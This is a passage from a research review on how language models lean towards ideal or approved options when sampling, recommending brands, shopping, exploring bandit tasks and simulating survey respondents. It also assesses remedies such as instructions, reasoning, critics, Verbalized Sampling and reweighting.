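Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave language models a *bandit* task, in which the agent chooses among several coloured buttons. Each button pays a random reward around its own hidden average, and the agent tries to collect as much as it can in 50 presses. At every step the model writes brief reasoning and ends with a line such as "ACTION=green". A program reads the colour and presses that button, so the model's sample is the action itself.

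The program then adds the button and its reward to the next prompt. An early bias toward green could reinforce itself, because a prompt full of green presses may make "green" a more likely answer.

Samples can also form a list of candidates, as when a user asks a model to suggest five cordless drills and buys one. The user can't choose a drill that isn't on the list.

An agent may keep recommending the same expensive drill for several reasons. The model may have a value bias, leaning towards the drill it rates as ideal even when the user asks about ordinary ones. It may favour a brand that appears often in its training data, or whichever drill comes first on the page. Or its answers may vary little, regardless of the drill's quality. Researchers can test for an order effect by shuffling the page, and for low variety by repeating the question. Value bias is harder to detect because they must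 know what is typical and what the model rates as ideal, then ask a question that doesn't request the ideal. Studies of agents rarely do this, since people usually want an agent to find something good.

### Listing options and comparing them

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, studied listing options and comparing them as separate tasks. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for 200 names of fictional cities, then showed models two of the names at a time and asked which they preferred. They also had models compare pairs of random numbers below 1,000 and pairs of common American first names from the census, but no model had generated those options, so only the city names were used in both tasks.

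The model listed the cities in themed runs. Names 66 to 69 are Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell, and the last 18 are places in the computer game The Sims 4. Once the model had started a theme, it tended to finish it, so 200 names in one reply may cover far fewer ideas than 200 independent draws would. The list also includes Rome and Athens, which are not fictional.

In the comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured ancient cities, mythical places and the Sims names under nearly every wording of the question. It disfavoured names based on chess and on medieval trades, such as Cooper's Barrel. The favoured themes only began at the 144th name, so an agent asking for 100 names would have missed them all. If a model's preferences determined what it listed first, the favoured names should have come early, as favourite dishes did when people thought about dinner. However, this was a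 single list, and the researchers made conflicting statements about how position in the list affects the comparisons.

The comparisons used five models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger number won 70% to 79% of the time. The first name that was more popular among babies born in 2020 won 65% to 75% of the time, while the one more popular in 1960 won 34% to 42%. The number of people of all ages with the name made no clear difference. The models thus preferred fashionable names to merely common ones, although every name was among the 100 most common for its sex, so rarity could have had little effect.

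Multiples of ten won only 37% to 52% of the ordinary comparisons, but well over half when Blumer and colleagues matched the numbers as closely as possible on other features, such as size. Ansari had found that tuned models almost never produce a multiple of ten when asked for a random number. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that an option can do well in a comparison even if a model would hardly ever generate it.

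Order affected some models' choices much more than others'. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the given name it saw first 82% of the time, while the other four models did so 51% to 57% of the time. With cities, GPT-5 Mini was biased against the first option, choosing it only 39% of the time.

The researchers asked the question in 50 wordings. Differences in wording accounted for 1% to 20% of the variation in results, depending on the model and the type of option. Some effects are easy to explain. For example, when asked which of two names it "would put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always picked the name that comes first alphabetically. The researchers found no obvious reason for the effects of most wordings.

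These results show stable preferences and order effects, but they can't reveal a value bias. In nearly all the wordings, the model was asked what it liked or would choose, so there was no typical answer from which it could deviate.

### Brands that never reach the list

Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked six models for up to five brands in each of five categories, including cordless drills, hiking jackets and coffee makers. The models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, and none could search the web. The researchers compiled the sets of competing brands mainly from market data, which let them notice brands that the models omitted. Each model answered each request 40 times, which gave 240 lists per category.

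Six models from three companies included DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi in every list of drills. Each list had room for only five brands, so only the order varied. (These figures may be rounded, since five cruise lines were also reported in every list of cruises, yet a sixth, Disney, appeared in a few.) The lists never included Craftsman or Black+Decker drills, L.L.Bean, Eddie Bauer or REI Co-op hiking jackets, or Braun or Philips coffee makers. A brand missing from 240 lists could still have up to about a 1.2% chance of appearing in each list, but a shopper who asks once or twice is very unlikely to see it.

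The clearest effect here is that the models recommend a narrow range of brands. The evidence that they favour familiar brands is mixed. Brands that shoppers think of readily were not recommended much more prominently, except to some extent for cruises. Online search volume for the brand was the best predictor of prominence, with a correlation of 0.63 after the researchers rescaled both measures. This doesn't show that searches cause recommendations, since a good product could attract both.

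For drills and jackets, the models also favoured expensive brands such as Milwaukee and Arc'teryx over mass-market ones. This preference did not hold across the other categories, so it is weak evidence of a pull towards an ideal. Most people would also take the request, "I am looking for a cordless drill", as asking for a recommendation. Asking which drill a randomly chosen household owns would be a better test, because a list of premium brands would then be wrong.

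Malthouse and colleagues next described particular customers without naming a brand, such as a teacher who needed a tough, affordable, waterproof jacket for school field trips. Across 20 such descriptions per category, Craftsman rose from never appearing to appearing in 35.4% of the lists, and L.L.Bean rose to 5.4%. When the researchers borrowed phrases from the companies' marketing, the figures were 81.3% and 88.5%. The models could therefore connect both brands with a suitable customer, but seldom listed them in response to ordinary requests. These omissions resemble those that cached values cause in people.

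*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared ideas from people and from GPT-4 for products that college students might buy for under $50. Potential buyers rated the model's ideas higher on average, and its ideas were seven times as likely to be in the top 10%. But they were also less novel and more alike. A generator that favours good options would produce this combination, and so would one that had learned from many descriptions of successful products. Increasing the number of ideas from 100 to 1,000 steadily widened their range, although the model still had difficulty producing some kinds of idea that people had thought of.

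### Position and labels in an online shop

Controlled shopping studies give the agent its options on the page, so they test how it chooses among options, not how it generates them. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) used a mock online shop that showed an agent eight versions of a product, such as toothpaste or a mousepad. The study randomly varied each item's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, then estimated how much each of these changed the agent's choice. The table shows the estimated effects on an item that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The last row is calculated from the study's price coefficients.

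| Change to the item | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label added | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label added | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating raised by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price doubled | 3.5% | 3.5% | 2.4% |

Position had effects of a similar size. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was at the bottom right of the page, and about five times as often when it was second or third in the top row. Moving it to the top left gave only half that increase. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash it offset only a 17% increase. The effect persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a page, and telling them to ignore position reduced it only slightly.

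Because the researchers assigned positions at random, product quality can't explain this effect. The response to "Overall Pick" is closer to the value bias, since the label marks a product as good, much as the grades did for glubbing. A shopper wants a good product, so it is sensible to give an endorsement some weight. This is a fault only if the agent gives the label more weight than the shop's endorsements deserve. The agents also often concentrated on a few products and never bought some of the others, and a new version of a model could favour different ones.

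In a later poster on the same project, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues list newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The effect of position still varied by model, but the poster does not report how large the effects were.

*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compares 7,000 shopping sessions run with five models to field data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more products than people did, and a low rank put them off less. Unlike people, they were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list. Position affected their final choices mostly when the models were set to low reasoning effort, so the amount of reasoning seems to matter. The field data come only from people, and the agents' sessions were experiments, so the comparison doesn't show what agents buy for real customers in real shops.

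### Accepting the first offer

In a market where sellers also have agents, options arrive one at a time. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated such a market at Microsoft, using invented restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, messaged them, received offers and paid for one. The first offer won 60% to 100% of the time, and third offers almost never succeeded.

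The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding quickly, but one of their results is below that range. When choosing among contractors, GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5. It is also unclear how much this habit harmed customers in this test. A companion test of position in the search results used three identical businesses. If the offers in this test were identical too, customers saved time by taking the first one and were no worse off.

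The agents did lose money in another experiment, where businesses differed. An order has value only if it meets every requirement, and that value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose the items cost $15 on average, so a complete order is worth $30. A customer who pays $14 gains $16 if the restaurant has everything they asked for, but loses $14 if it lacks the outdoor seating they required. When the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100, the total gain to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

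Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists lead agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers may arrive first. But GPT-4o had the smallest loss even though it always took the first offer in some conditions, so accepting offers too quickly can't be the whole explanation.

The agents behaved much like Simon's satisficers with a low aspiration level: the order in which they saw the options affected their choices. A pull towards an ideal does not explain this, because it should have made the agents hold out for something better. The effect of order also differs from that of position on the page. GPT-4.1 favoured the top row in the mock shop, but in the simulated market it chose about equally often from each place in the search results.

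### Settling early on a few actions

In tests by Schmied and colleagues, bandit agents stopped trying new buttons within about ten presses. With ten buttons, the two larger versions of Google's Gemma 2 model tried only 65% of them in 50 presses, and the smallest version tried 40%. With 20 buttons, the largest versions tried 45%. An agent pressing at random would, on average, try 99.5% of ten buttons and 92% of 20. The models still earned more than a random agent because they kept pressing the best button they had found, though it may not have been the best one available.

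The researchers call this *greediness*, and distinguish it from copying, in which a model follows whatever is most common in its prompt. To test for copying, they filled the prompt with up to 100 repetitions of one button. The smallest model then chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low. The largest did so only 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance, and mostly chose the button with the best record.

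Sivaprasad suggests in a talk abstract that value bias could explain why language models explore greedily. The largest model's behaviour loosely fits this explanation, but its information about which buttons were good came from the rewards in the prompt. Any program that maximises reward without deliberately exploring would behave the same way.

A value bias might even increase exploration, if it led models to overestimate the rewards of untried options. A standard method of exploration, the *upper confidence bound*, adds a bonus to the estimated reward of any option that the agent has seldom tried. Suppose that the best button so far gives an average reward of 0.5, and that untried buttons give 0. An agent with accurate estimates will keep pressing the best button, but one that estimates 0.8 for an untried button will press that instead. The bias would cause greediness only if it applied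 to actions already in the prompt and not to untried ones, and nobody appears to have tested whether it does.

Early luck is a simpler explanation for some of these failures. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes 30 runs in which an agent delegated 50 tasks in a row, each to one of two helper agents. The delegating agents tended to settle on one helper within a few rounds, and it was frequently the worse one. Suppose one helper succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%. An agent that tries each once and keeps whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie, will settle on the worse helper in a quarter of runs, even with no prior preference for either.

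Raising the temperature does not make a language-model agent explore, because exploring requires choosing the options it knows least about, and random noise does that only by chance. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested two-option bandits and found that more randomness mainly changed how the behaviour looked, while the underlying strategy stayed rigid.

Models also searched too narrowly in larger problems. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), they had a limited number of queries to find the highest point of an unknown function. They often found a minor peak early and spent most of their remaining queries near it. Simple programs that first searched broadly and then concentrated on the best area beat them on every task.

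Reasoning models can also describe exploration without doing much of it. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose which candidates to test next. They mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, but explored less than every predictive statistical method in the comparison. Stronger stated intentions to explore were not associated with newer or rarer choices.

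## Tests of ways to reduce the bias

### Instructions

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to lean towards the ideal. Sivaprasad and colleagues tried this on GPT-4 in the glubbing task by adding a warning to one of their requests for a number. When high numbers had the best grades, they told the model not to sample higher than likely values, and its answers averaged 46.98 hours, compared with its reported average of 44.52. When low numbers had the best grades, they told it not to sample lower than likely values, and its answers averaged 40.35 hours, compared with its reported average of 44.68. The table compares these shifts with those for the same request without the warning.

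| Request | Shift when high numbers are best | Shift when low numbers are best |
|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 2.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| With the warning | 2.5 hours | 4.3 hours |

The warning didn't help in either condition. The larger downward shift may be chance, because when low numbers are best, GPT-4's answers vary so much that two averages of 100 runs would differ by 3 hours or more about one time in 20. The warning was also easy to satisfy. On a list with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15, 47 is one of the most likely numbers, so GPT-4 could follow the instruction exactly and still give answers shifted towards the ideal.

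In *Prescriptive Bias in LLM Sampling*, by contrast, GPT-4o mini showed an average pull of only −0.007 of the distance from average to ideal when told to ignore the grades. This instruction mentioned the grades directly, and the prompt contained no medical advice. The twelve listed values also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 5.4 hours. The shift in the product formula is proportional to the variance, so the same preference would move an answer only about an eighth as far. A shift of 2.3 hours would shrink to 0.3 hours, which rounding to a whole number could hide. The prompts also included no plain request for a number, so there may have been no bias to remove.

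Researchers who simulate opinion polls can check such instructions against the answers of real people. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, measured how far models' answers were from those of American survey respondents on nine questions with a socially approved answer, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible distance). Neutral wording, which asked what a described respondent would think instead of "what do you think", reduced the distance from 0.314 to 0.249 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.198 to 0.148 for GPT-4.1-mini, but increased it from 0.178 to 0.221 for Llama-3.1-70B. Only the change for Llama-3.1-8B was clearly larger than the variation between questions.

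Appeals to honesty did worse. When Chapala and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini for sincere answers and promised not to judge them, its distance rose to 0.263. Telling the model to put reasoning before emotion raised the distance to 0.240.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, also found that asking a model about someone else reduces bias. They studied models' tendency to give kinder, safer or more socially approved answers than real people do. The bias is small. For social desirability, one of the two categories where it was largest, answers shifted by an average of about 0.3 of a step on a five-option question. In the three models they tested with different framings, the bias appeared under every framing, but it was largest when the model answered as itself, smaller when it played a described person, and smallest when it predicted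 which option that person would choose.

In *CogBias* (2026), a debiasing instruction reduced biases caused by how a question is framed but increased biases in financial reasoning, such as mental accounting (treating money differently depending on where it came from).

### Step-by-step reasoning

Li and colleagues asked GLM-5, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the same survey questions with step-by-step reasoning on and off. Reasoning reduced the lean in all three models, but a small lean remained in most categories. This is the most direct evidence that reasoning weakens a pull towards approved answers. It comes from multiple-choice questions, and no one appears to have repeated the glubbing task or the survey of familiar quantities with reasoning on and off.

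Reasoning can also make behaviour more varied without making it more realistic. In Andric (2026), *Diversity Without Fidelity*, groups of five agents negotiated a regulation for up to 15 turns, after which an authority decided anything unresolved. None of the 135 runs with reasoning ended in agreement, and one of the 180 runs without it did. In a scenario about electricity cuts, DeepSeek V3.2 agents with reasoning made concessions in 93% of runs, and each run unfolded differently, yet all 15 ended without agreement. Real negotiations of this kind reach full consensus about a third of the time. Most runs reached agreement when the agents kept short notes on concessions and open issues, so the rules did not make agreement impossible.

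This failure to agree shows that varied answers can still be wrong as a group, though it is not a value bias. Andric also cites a 2025 benchmark in which using more computation while answering did not bring models closer to the distribution of human answers.

Reasoning helps much more when the model can calculate the right answer. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models problems that required combining a test result with how common a condition was. Spelling out the arithmetic in short steps almost eliminated the errors. A model can't calculate how much television people watch in this way unless the prompt includes data.

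### A model as critic

A second model, or a second call to the same one, could score each sample and reject the bad ones. Sivaprasad and colleagues had a critic rate how likely each glubbing sample was to belong to the listed numbers. The correlation between ratings and samples was 0.22 when high numbers had the best grades and −0.65 when low numbers did, so in both conditions samples nearer the ideal tended to get higher ratings.

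An accurate critic should have done the opposite. When low numbers were best, GPT-4's samples in the original experiment averaged 36.5 on lists with a mean of 45. Most of the higher samples were therefore more typical of the list and should have scored better.

A critic with the same bias as the samples misjudges which samples are likely. Suppose the true mean is 45, with a standard deviation of 15, and value shifts both the average sample and the critic's estimate of the mean to 52. In reality, 38 is about 1.5 times as common as 60, but this critic would rate 60 as about 1.3 times as likely as 38. If it rejected the samples it rated least likely, it would remove equal numbers from both sides of 52, and the rest would still average 52.

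Even an unbiased critic could not detect the shift from one sample, because 52 is an ordinary number on such a list. The bias shows only in the average of many samples. With a standard deviation of 15 hours, a shift of 7 hours takes about 18 samples to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, and a shift of 2.5 hours takes about 144.

Sivaprasad and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.447 for an "unbiased" critic when high numbers were best, and suggest that such a critic could help. But by their reasoning about the other critic, 0.447 would indicate a stronger lean towards the ideal than 0.22. They say little about how the "unbiased" critic worked, except that it requires knowing the source of the bias in advance.

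A critic may do better when told which bias to look for. Li and colleagues showed three models their own survey answers and asked whether each answer reflected the described person's background or the model's own preference. The revised answers were closer to those of real people but still didn't match them. Some of the improvement may come from the question itself, which implies that the first answer was wrong.

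### Several answers with probabilities

A tuned model that gives one answer tends to give the most typical one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace this partly to the raters who guide preference training. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and used two base models to measure how predictable each answer's text was. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful.

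This preference fits the earlier formula for inherited rewards, h(y) + c log π₀(y), where h is now an answer's real quality. Zhang and colleagues estimated c at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. Part of c may reflect real quality, because predictable answers may be clearer, which a correctness rating does not measure.

As before, such a reward raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + c/β. Suppose this exponent is 3 and three jokes have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Tuning changes these to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, even if people find the jokes equally funny.

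Verbalized Sampling is a prompt that asks the model for several answers, such as five, each with a probability. The user can also limit the request to answers with probabilities below 10%. Zhang and colleagues argue that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a well-known joke, while the most typical reply to a request for several jokes with their probabilities resembles the range of jokes in the training text.

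Verbalized Sampling produced poems, stories and jokes that were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct requests, by an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. On poems, a tuned 70-billion-parameter model kept about 67% of its base model's variety with Verbalized Sampling and 24% without it. On a scale from 1 to 4, human raters scored the variety of jokes at 1.83 for direct requests and 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling. However, jokes from a plain request for a list scored 2.93, so asking for probabilities as well added little for jokes.

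Another comparison, in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), found no clear benefit from asking for probabilities. GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers to simple questions. It covered 92.8% of the correct answers when the prompt just asked for all of them, and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4% with the first prompt and 93.8% with the second.

A prompt can make samples more varied without reducing their value bias. In the hobby example, raising likelihood to the power of 4 narrowed the spread of samples and cut the shift caused by value to a quarter of its size. A prompt that undid the exponent but kept the value factor would restore the variety and quadruple the shift. A prompt that fully recovered the base model's distribution would also remove any value bias added by tuning, but would leave any bias learned from the training text.

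Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing value bias when they simulated people deciding how much to donate to a children's charity. Verbalized Sampling brought the distribution of donations closer to that of real participants. This is encouraging because giving is the approved choice, but they measured only the overall distance between the distributions, which doesn't show whether the simulated people were too generous. In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for the names of US states that closely matched how often each name appears in a large collection of web text. A model that matches the text this way would also reproduce any bias in it.

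Another way to increase variety is to sample a model's answers while it reasons in different languages. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this covers a broader range of values, but their average could still lean towards the ideal.

When the user wants one accurate number, asking the model to weight its estimates by probability can make the answer less accurate. Jhang separated the effect of requesting these weights from the effect of using them. Requesting them raised three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points compared with requesting several estimates without weights. Once the model had given its weights, using them instead of a plain average changed the errors by less than 0.1 percentage points. In one of Jhang's examples, a model gave five estimates of the chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a truck for a living: 0.5%,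 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%. The weighted average was 1.9%, and the plain average was 2.3%.

### Scoring candidates before acting

An agent can avoid acting on a raw sample by generating several actions and scoring them first. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, built this into an agent that repairs software. For each fault, one model writes a list of criteria, such as which files the repair should change. At every step the agent proposes several actions, and a second model, the guide, scores how promising the repair would look after each one. The agent's probabilities then become

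q(a) ∝ π(a) × exp(βu(a))

where π(a) is the agent's original probability for action a, u(a) is the guide's score, and β sets how much the score matters. The table gives an invented example with β = 3.

| Proposed action | Original probability | Guide's score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests again | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Read the failing function | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Edit a file | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

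The agent keeps only the highest-scoring actions. In the fastest version it keeps one and carries it out, so the original probabilities affect only which actions it proposes. When it keeps several and samples among them, the formula gives common actions extra weight a second time, because the agent has already drawn its candidates from π. With enough draws, weighting the candidates by exp(βu(a)) alone would give the intended distribution.

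Scoring each step takes much less compute than generating many complete repairs and picking the best. If proposing or scoring an action takes 1 unit of compute and carrying it out takes 20, eight complete attempts of 50 steps would take 8 × 50 × 21 = 8,400 units, plus the compute needed to judge them. Proposing and scoring eight actions at each step, then carrying out one, would take 50 × (8 + 8 + 20) = 1,800 units.

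This formula again multiplies likelihood by value, so scoring deliberately favours high-value options. This improves decisions if the scores reflect the present situation, but it worsens the value bias if they reflect the same general ideal as the proposals. Han and colleagues trained the guide partly on pairs of repairs in which one passed the software's tests and the other failed, so its scores are based partly on test results from outside the model. The rest of its training relied on another model's judgement.

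### Correcting a known tilt

To estimate accurately what is typical, the agent needs weights that remove the effect of value instead of adding it. As in the lottery-ticket example, each sample's importance weight is its true probability divided by the probability of drawing it. If the samples follow p(x) × exp(v(x)), the weight is proportional to exp(−v(x)).

In the earlier example of preference training with β = 1, answers of 3, 2 and 1 hours of television had rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Their weights are therefore 1, 0.37 and 0.14. Out of 100 samples from the tuned model, about 28 would be 3 hours, 38 would be 2 and 34 would be 1, for an average of 1.9. With the weights, they count as 28, 14 and 4.6 samples, and the average returns to the base model's 2.5:

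(28 × 3 + 14 × 2 + 4.6 × 1) / (28 + 14 + 4.6) = 2.5

The correction reduces precision somewhat, because most of the samples now have little weight. By a standard approximation, these 100 samples give about as much precision as 64 untilted ones. With a stronger tilt, at β = 0.25, the model answers "3 hours" only about once in 500 samples. A set of 100 would usually not include that answer, and reweighting the other samples could not restore it.

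In practice, nobody knows v exactly, so Li and colleagues estimate the tilt by asking each survey question twice, once with a description of a person and once with a neutral prompt that describes nobody. They raise the neutral-prompt probabilities to a power s, which sets the strength of the correction. They then divide the probabilities for the described person by these values and rescale the results to sum to one. Suppose a model gives the approved answer a probability of 0.8 for a described person and 0.7 for the neutral prompt. The corrected probability is 0.72 with s = 0.5 and 0.63 with s = 1.

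For Qwen3-32B, a strength of about 0.5 brought all six categories of the bias close to zero. Full strength pushed several of them below the level of real people, probably because the neutral answers contain information as well as bias. If 70% of people really give the approved answer, dividing by 0.7 removes a fact about the population. A strength of 0.5 also worked for GPT-4.1-mini, but on the same collection of surveys. A user without human data could not check whether it suits new questions.

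The correction also targets less than the full distribution of answers. Li and colleagues' main measure depends only on the average position of the answers, so it would be zero even if every simulated person chose the middle option while real people split evenly between the extremes. Changing the temperature did not improve even the average, which moved by at most 0.01 for GPT-4.1-mini. This fits the earlier calculation, in which temperature changed the spread but not the mean.

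### Real data and random number generators

A user who wants a random draw can use an ordinary program to make it. In the glubbing task, the prompt contained 100 numbers, and a program could have picked among them at random. Its picks would have had the correct average and spread, regardless of the numbers' grades. Asking a tuned model to pick at random is less reliable, as the earlier tests of random sampling showed.

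If the user has only the share of a population with each value, the program can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and look up the matching value. In the earlier television example, 20% of the answers were 1 hour, 35% were 2 and 25% were 3. Numbers up to 0.20 give 1 hour, the next ones up to 0.55 give 2, and the next up to 0.80 give 3, so a draw of 0.63 gives 3 hours. To simulate a person in conversation, the program can draw the value first, put it in the prompt, and have the language model write the rest.

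The shares must come from real data. If a model supplies them from memory, they may already contain the bias, which the program would then reproduce. Even a single real figure may help. In *Prescriptive Bias in LLM Sampling*, GPT-4o mini came closest to outside data when the prompt stated the real average and asked for a realistic next step towards the ideal. It did less well when asked to predict typical behaviour without that figure. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covered only ten quantities and averaged distances in different units.

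Developers who have enough real examples can also train the model on them. In the donation experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 739 real conversations simulated donors about as well as the much stronger GPT-4.1 did with Verbalized Sampling. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs are too varied before this kind of training and others' are not varied enough, and that training on examples from the target population can correct either problem. The paper measured variety, so researchers still need to compare outputs with real averages to find out whether such training also removes a lean towards the ideal.
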